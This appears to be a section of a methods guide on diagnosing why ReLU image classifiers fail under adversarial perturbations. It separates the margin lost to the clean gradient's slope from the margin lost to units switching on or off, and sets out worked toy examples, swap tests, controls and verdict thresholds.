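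In *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness*, Croce, Rauber and Hein (2019) extended the search through linear regions to convolutional and residual networks, the largest with over 2.8 million units. They found that PGD, DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner could greatly overestimate L2 robustness, especially in networks trained against L-infinity attacks or for provable robustness.

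Gradient attacks can also miss activation-switching vulnerability because no gradient passes through a unit that is off. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Boosting Gradient for White-Box Adversarial Attacks*, call this "wrong blocking" when the unit is close to turning on and a higher output would raise the loss. Their method, ADV-ReLU, ranks such units by their closeness to zero and the loss gradient at their outputs, then lets the gradient through a small share of them as if they were on. It also blocks the gradient at some units that are on but would soon turn off. Both steps change the gradient the attacker follows without changing the network's outputs. Liu and colleagues report that adding ADV-ReLU to existing attacks reduced the L2 size of perturbations on ImageNet.

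At A, passing the gradient through the x₂ unit changes the margin's gradient from (−1, 0) to (−1, −30). The attacker would then change x₂, which FGSM leaves unchanged.

The attacks should target many competing classes. In *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network kept 55.26% accuracy under an attack that always targeted the highest-scoring wrong class. An attack that targeted each class separately reduced this to 49.79%. If there are too many classes to try, the slope distances from *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* can determine which to attack first.

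The experimenter runs several attacks with restarts, keeps the shortest perturbation, and shortens it to the first point on its line where another class ties with the predicted one. Later steps use the predicted class's margin over that class. *Neural Expansion* (2026) chooses the competing class the same way when calculating the distance to the boundary along a given direction.

### Step 2: compare the size with the linear prediction

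The linear prediction for the size of the shortest successful perturbation is the slope distance from the one-region guarantee:

$$\frac{m(x)}{\lVert\nabla m(x)\rVert_*}.$$

The asterisk marks the dual norm. The gradient's dual norm is the fastest rate at which the margin can change per unit of perturbation size. It is the gradient's Euclidean length for L2 perturbations, the sum of its entries' absolute values for L-infinity perturbations, and the largest of those absolute values for L1 perturbations. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) proves this formula is exact for linear classifiers. *Evading classifiers in discrete domains with provable optimality guarantees* (2018) applies it to non-linear classifiers by assuming their linear approximation is correct. *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization* (2018) gives the L2 version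 for the scores of two classes.

The distance ratio divides the size of the perturbation d from step 1 by this prediction:

$$\rho=\frac{\lVert d\rVert\,\lVert\nabla m(x)\rVert_*}{m(x)}.$$

The ratio is 1 at B and 0.13 at A. A ratio near 1 suggests that slope is the dominant source, and a ratio far below 1 suggests switching. A ratio above 1 means that the margin fell more slowly than the clean gradient predicted for the most harmful direction.

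A low ratio is strong evidence. The slope share is the fraction of the fall in margin that the slope part accounts for. When d ends exactly on the decision boundary, the whole margin has gone, so

$$\text{slope share}=\frac{-\nabla m(x)\cdot d}{m(x)}\le\rho .$$

The inequality holds because the dual norm limits how much the slope part can lower the margin. At A, the slope part therefore accounts for at most 13% of the fall, and switching for at least 87%. This is true even if the attack did not find the shortest perturbation, because a shorter one for the same class would have an even lower ratio. Overestimating the distance can therefore lead us to miss switching, but not to mistake a slope failure for a switching failure.

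A ratio near 1 is weaker evidence. Consider the origin in a network with margin

$$m(x_1,x_2)=1-x_1-\mathrm{ReLU}(10x_2-9).$$

The slope predicts a distance of 1, and the shortest adversarial perturbation, (0.099, 0.990), has length 0.995. Their ratio is almost 1, but the slope share is only 10% because the perturbation is nearly perpendicular to the clean gradient and relies on the unit switching on.

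Yousefzadeh and O'Leary measured this ratio on their ship-and-plane network, which had 12 layers, 200 input values per image and a smooth activation function. The linear prediction was too short by a factor of about 2 for images within 0.01 of the boundary, and by a factor of 20 or more for some images farther away. Non-linearity therefore protected these images, though this is only one small network. The factor of 2 near the boundary is puzzling, because a smooth function should look almost linear over a short enough distance. Either the network's output curves sharply even at that scale or the estimate includes a constant factor. Running the same code on a linear classifier, where the ratio must be 1, would help show which explanation is right.

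The gradient's direction was more useful than the distance it predicted. Following that direction until the decision changed gave a distance averaging 1.06 times that to the closest boundary point found. For 7% of the images, however, this path left the range of valid images before it reached a boundary.

The margin in this ratio must be a difference in scores, not in probabilities. For a linear classifier with two classes, using probabilities gives a ratio of

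$$\frac{m}{\sinh m}.$$

With a score margin of 3, this ratio is 0.30, so a classifier with no units would seem to fail by switching. The error arises because the probabilities change very slowly when the classifier is confident, which lowers the ratio. It therefore cannot explain the high ratios that Yousefzadeh and O'Leary found.

The loss is unsuitable too, because its gradient can grow even when the scores are linear. In *Why Adversarial Training of ReLU Networks Is Difficult?*, Cheng, Xin and colleagues (2022) derived exponential growth with the number of attack steps when the activation pattern is nearly constant, and observed roughly exponential growth in three networks trained on MNIST.

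### Step 3: calculate the shares

Computing the slope share requires only the clean gradient, the perturbation and the margin. The switching share is 100% minus the slope share.

*Neural Expansion* derives an equation that connects the shares to distance. Let u be a direction of size 1, and let W be the switching part for the perturbation that reaches the boundary along u. In the present notation, the distance to the boundary in that direction is

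$$\frac{m(x)+W}{-\nabla m(x)\cdot u}.$$

Without W, this is the distance the clean slope predicts along u. Dividing the actual distance by that prediction gives 1 + W/m(x), which equals the slope share. A slope share of 20% means the boundary is at one fifth of the predicted distance. *Neural Expansion* then takes absolute values to obtain a lower bound, which discards the sign of the remainder. The shares keep that sign, which shows whether the remainder helped the attacker.

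A share can exceed 100% when one part protects the decision. For the margin

$$m(x)=1-2x+1.5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.2),$$

the clean slope at x = 0 predicts failure at x = 0.5. But the unit turns on at 0.2 and flattens the function, so the margin reaches zero only at x = 1.4. The slope part is −2.8 and the switching part is +1.8, which gives shares of 280% and −180%. The opposite can also happen. If a successful perturbation moves in a direction in which the clean gradient predicts a rising margin, its slope share is negative and its switching share exceeds 100%.

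Step 5 requires the locations of the crossings, though the shares can be computed without them. ExactLine, the method in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, finds all the crossings in a ReLU network. The changes in margin on the pieces must add up to the total change, so comparing the two is a useful check on the code.

Sampling gradients at regular intervals takes less computation but can be inaccurate. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* found average errors of 24% to 45% for integrated gradients on three CIFAR-10 networks with the recommended number of samples. Sometimes five samples gave an accurate answer when four or six gave a poor one. Sotoudeh and Thakur therefore accepted a sample size only if the error was below 5% at that size and stayed below 5% with up to five more samples. The same rule would suit an estimate of where the margin falls along an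 adversarial path.

### Step 4: swap the activation patterns

The experimenter records which units are on at the clean and perturbed inputs, then runs each input with the other's pattern. To impose a pattern, the code multiplies each unit's pre-activation by its recorded 1 or 0 instead of applying the ReLU, so a unit marked as on passes negative values too. Croce, Rauber and Hein describe how to write a network with a fixed pattern as one affine function. They also fix which value a max-pooling layer selects, while batch normalisation is already affine.

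The table gives the four margins when the perturbation raises only x₂, by 0.133 at A and 0.0133 at B.

| Input | Activation pattern | Margin for A | Margin for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | 1 | 0.4 |
| Perturbed | Clean | 1 | 0 |
| Clean | Perturbed | 4 | 0.4 |
| Perturbed | Perturbed | 0 | 0 |

Running the perturbed input with the clean activation pattern gives exactly the linear prediction, m(x) + ∇m(x)·d. For A, the margin stays at 1, so the perturbation would be harmless if no unit could switch. For B, the margin falls to 0 even with the pattern fixed. This result must agree with the slope share from step 3, so it checks both calculations but is not independent evidence.

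The margin is 4 because the perturbed pattern forces the x₂ unit on at A, where its input is −1. The unit therefore outputs −1, and its weight of −3 adds 3 to the margin. This margin is the value the affine function around the perturbed input would have if it extended back to A, and the network never produces it in ordinary use.

Changing only the input at A leaves the margin unchanged, and changing only the pattern raises it by 3. Changing both lowers it by 1. The combined effect is 4 lower than the sum of the separate effects, because the rise in x₂ lowers the margin only when the unit is on.

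Swapping can also test the assumption in Cheng and colleagues' theory that attacks barely change the activation pattern. They report that the theory's predicted perturbations matched real ones well on sixteen ReLU networks. Imposing the clean pattern would directly measure how much the few switches that do occur affect the margin. In a deep network, an experimenter can fix one layer's pattern at a time to find where the important switches occur.

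Swapping is easy in networks where a separate linear network decides which units are on. Rao, Lakshminarayanan and Rajkumar (2025) studied such networks in *Interpreting Adversarial Attacks and Defences using Architectures with Enhanced Interpretability*. Rao and colleagues state that an attacker can alter the output only by changing which paths are active. However, their formula for the output also contains the perturbed input values, which could affect the output even if the active paths stayed the same. An experimenter could measure that effect by giving the clean input to the linear network and the perturbed input to the rest.

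In a convolutional version of these networks, an attack raised the overlap between the active units of one pair of classes from 59.7% to 78.1% after ordinary training, but only from 66.2% to 70.2% after adversarial training. The overlap does not measure how much each switch changed the margin. Unlike in a ReLU network, the value that a gate lets through need not be near zero when the gate opens, so the output can change almost abruptly.

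### Why the starting point matters

The dominant source can change if we split the same change using the gradient at the perturbed input instead of the original input. At A's perturbed version, the x₂ unit is on and the gradient is (−1, −30), so the slope part is −30 × 0.133 = −4. The actual change is −1, so the switching part is +3.

| Starting point for A | Slope part | Switching part | Total |
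|---|---|---|---|
| Clean input | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Perturbed input | −4 | +3 | −1 |

Both splits are correct. On the path back from the perturbed input, the margin rises steeply until the unit turns off, then stops rising. From the perturbed input's side, the slope seems to cause the loss of margin and switching seems to limit it.

The reversal follows from the earlier formula for crossings, which gives contributions of opposite sign from the two ends of the path. A crossing at fraction t of the path contributes (1 − t)·a·|v| measured from the clean end and −t·a·|v| measured from the perturbed end, where a is the unit's effect on the margin and |v| is how fast its input changes. For A's crossing, t is 3/4 and a·|v| is −4, so the contribution is −1 from the clean end and +3 from the perturbed end.

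Averaging the two splits would give A a slope part of −2 and a switching part of +1, which would suggest that switching protected it. The clean input is the better starting point because its split shows whether the danger could have been detected from the clean gradient, and at A it could not. The split from the perturbed end shows whether the function is steep there, which may help in designing a defence but does not identify the source of A's fragility.

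### Step 5: undo the most harmful crossings

If the switching share is large, the experimenter next tests how many units are responsible. She ranks the crossings by their contribution to the change in margin, holds the most harmful few in their clean state, and runs the perturbed input again. A held unit that was off stays off, and one that was on still passes its input through, even if that input turns negative. At A, holding the x₂ unit off raises the perturbed margin from 0 back to 1.

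The ranking must use each switch's contribution to the margin, because a large change in a unit may have no effect on it. *Explainable Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks Using Activation Profiles* (2021) examines an image of a zero that an attack caused the network to classify as a nine. Some units responded very differently to the original and attacked images but seemed to play no role in changing the prediction. ADV-ReLU is closer to the proposed ranking because it considers both a unit's distance from zero and its effect on the loss. But it ranks units while the attack searches for a perturbation, whereas step 5 ranks the switches that the perturbation caused.

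If the original label returns in this test, that is only weak evidence that activation switching dominates. The shortest adversarial perturbation ends exactly on the decision boundary, where the margin is zero, so undoing a switch that lowered the margin only slightly still restores the label. The experimenter should therefore report how much of the original margin returns. In the earlier one-value example, m(x) = 2 − x − 10·max(x − 1, 0), holding the unit off brings the margin back to 0.91, which is 83% of the original 1.1.

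The test also needs a control in which the experimenter holds the same number of randomly chosen crossings from the same layers. *Input-specific Attention Subnetworks for Adversarial Detection* (2022) argues that adversarial inputs depend on particular combinations of parameters, so slight changes to a network can make these inputs harmless. If the random crossings restore as much of the margin as the top-ranked ones, the ranking has not found a special group of units.

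Rao and colleagues made a similar comparison by disabling the gates whose switching boundaries were farthest from the data, those whose boundaries were nearest, or a random set. Disabling gates chosen by distance significantly reduced an adversarially trained network's accuracy on both clean and attacked images, and they concluded that the more distant gates matter for robustness. But disabling a gate also changes how the network handles clean images. Holding a unit in the state it has on the clean image leaves the clean output unchanged, so any recovery comes from undoing switches.

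In a deep network, holding one unit fixed changes the inputs to later units, which may then switch too, so the recovered margin may not equal the sum of the contributions in the ranking. Running the network twice, once with the later units free to switch and once with them fixed in their perturbed states, would show how much their switching affects the recovered margin. If no small group of units restores much of the margin, switching may still be the source, with its effect spread over many units.

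### Controls

Random perturbations of the same size provide a baseline. *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* concludes that the boundary is close in only a few directions, so most random perturbations should leave the decision unchanged. For linear classifiers, *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) derives a formal relation between robustness to random noise and to adversarial perturbations. The comparison should use the slope and switching parts themselves rather than their shares of the total change in margin, which are unreliable on a random path because the total may be close to zero. If the switching part is as large on random paths as on the adversarial path, the attacker has probably not found an unusually harmful set of switches.

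The test needs more than one adversarial example, because the three perturbations tested earlier at A had switching shares of 0%, 60% and 100%. It makes sense to collect several examples from different attacks and restarts, and to keep those whose perturbations are at most 10% longer than the shortest. The average gap between Carlini–Wagner and the region search was at most 9% in Croce and Hein's tests, so length differences below 10% may reflect the attack more than the network.

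The input must be correctly classified before the attack. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) used 3,000 correctly classified Fashion-MNIST images per network to study the paths that PGD takes. The average loss curves and the agreement between successive gradients were similar in adversarially trained networks with very different robustness. The number of steps before the label changed distinguished those networks better. The shape of an attack path is therefore a poor measure of a network's robustness. Likewise, knowing whether slope or switching dominates identifies the source of fragility but not its severity, so the experimenter should also report the perturbation's size.

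The split applies to the straight line from the clean input to the final adversarial example, not to the route the attack took.

Some layers have no activation pattern to freeze. Layer normalisation, common in transformers, rescales values using the mean and spread of the current input. Freezing these two numbers would ignore their effect on the gradient, so the result would no longer equal the linear prediction. Replacing the whole layer with its linear approximation at the clean input solves this problem, and also works for attention layers.

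For smooth activations, the experimenter replaces each activation σ with its tangent line at the unit's clean input z₀:

$$\sigma(z_0)+\sigma'(z_0)(z-z_0).$$

When every non-linear part of the network is replaced this way, the output for the perturbed input again matches the linear prediction exactly. Step 5 then ranks units by how much each one's deviation from its tangent line lowers the margin, and keeps the few that lower it most on their tangent lines.

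### Verdicts

The experimenter should fix the thresholds, the norm, the attacks and the rule for choosing the competing class before running the tests. Otherwise, they could easily pick a threshold afterwards that makes a slope share of 60% support the verdict they expected. The thresholds below are a reasonable convention, but not an established standard.

| Verdict | Slope share in at least four of five near-shortest examples |
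|---|---|
| Slope | 75% or more |
| Switching | 25% or less |
| Mixed | Between these values, or no agreement between examples |

A mixed result can mean that each perturbation works through both sources, or that different perturbations work through different sources. The shares for each perturbation show which is the case.

Applying the thresholds to the shortest L2 perturbation in each made-up example gives the following results. C = (−0.99, 0.12) and D = (−0.99, 0) are the other two inputs to the two-unit network.

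| Input | Distance ratio | Slope share | Switching share | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.13 | 0.4% | 99.6% | Switching |
| B | 1 | 100% | 0% | Slope |
| C | 1 | 100% | 0% | Slope |
| D | 0.08 | 0.3% | 99.7% | Switching |
| Origin of the network with ratio near 1 | 0.995 | 10% | 90% | Switching |
| Input with protective switching | 2.8 | 280% | −180% | Slope |

If every attack on an input fails, the test can't show which source dominates. The input may be robust, or gradient masking may have defeated the attacks. A survey of many images should report such inputs separately, because gradient attacks can miss weaknesses like the one at A, and leaving the failures out could make switching seem rarer than it is.
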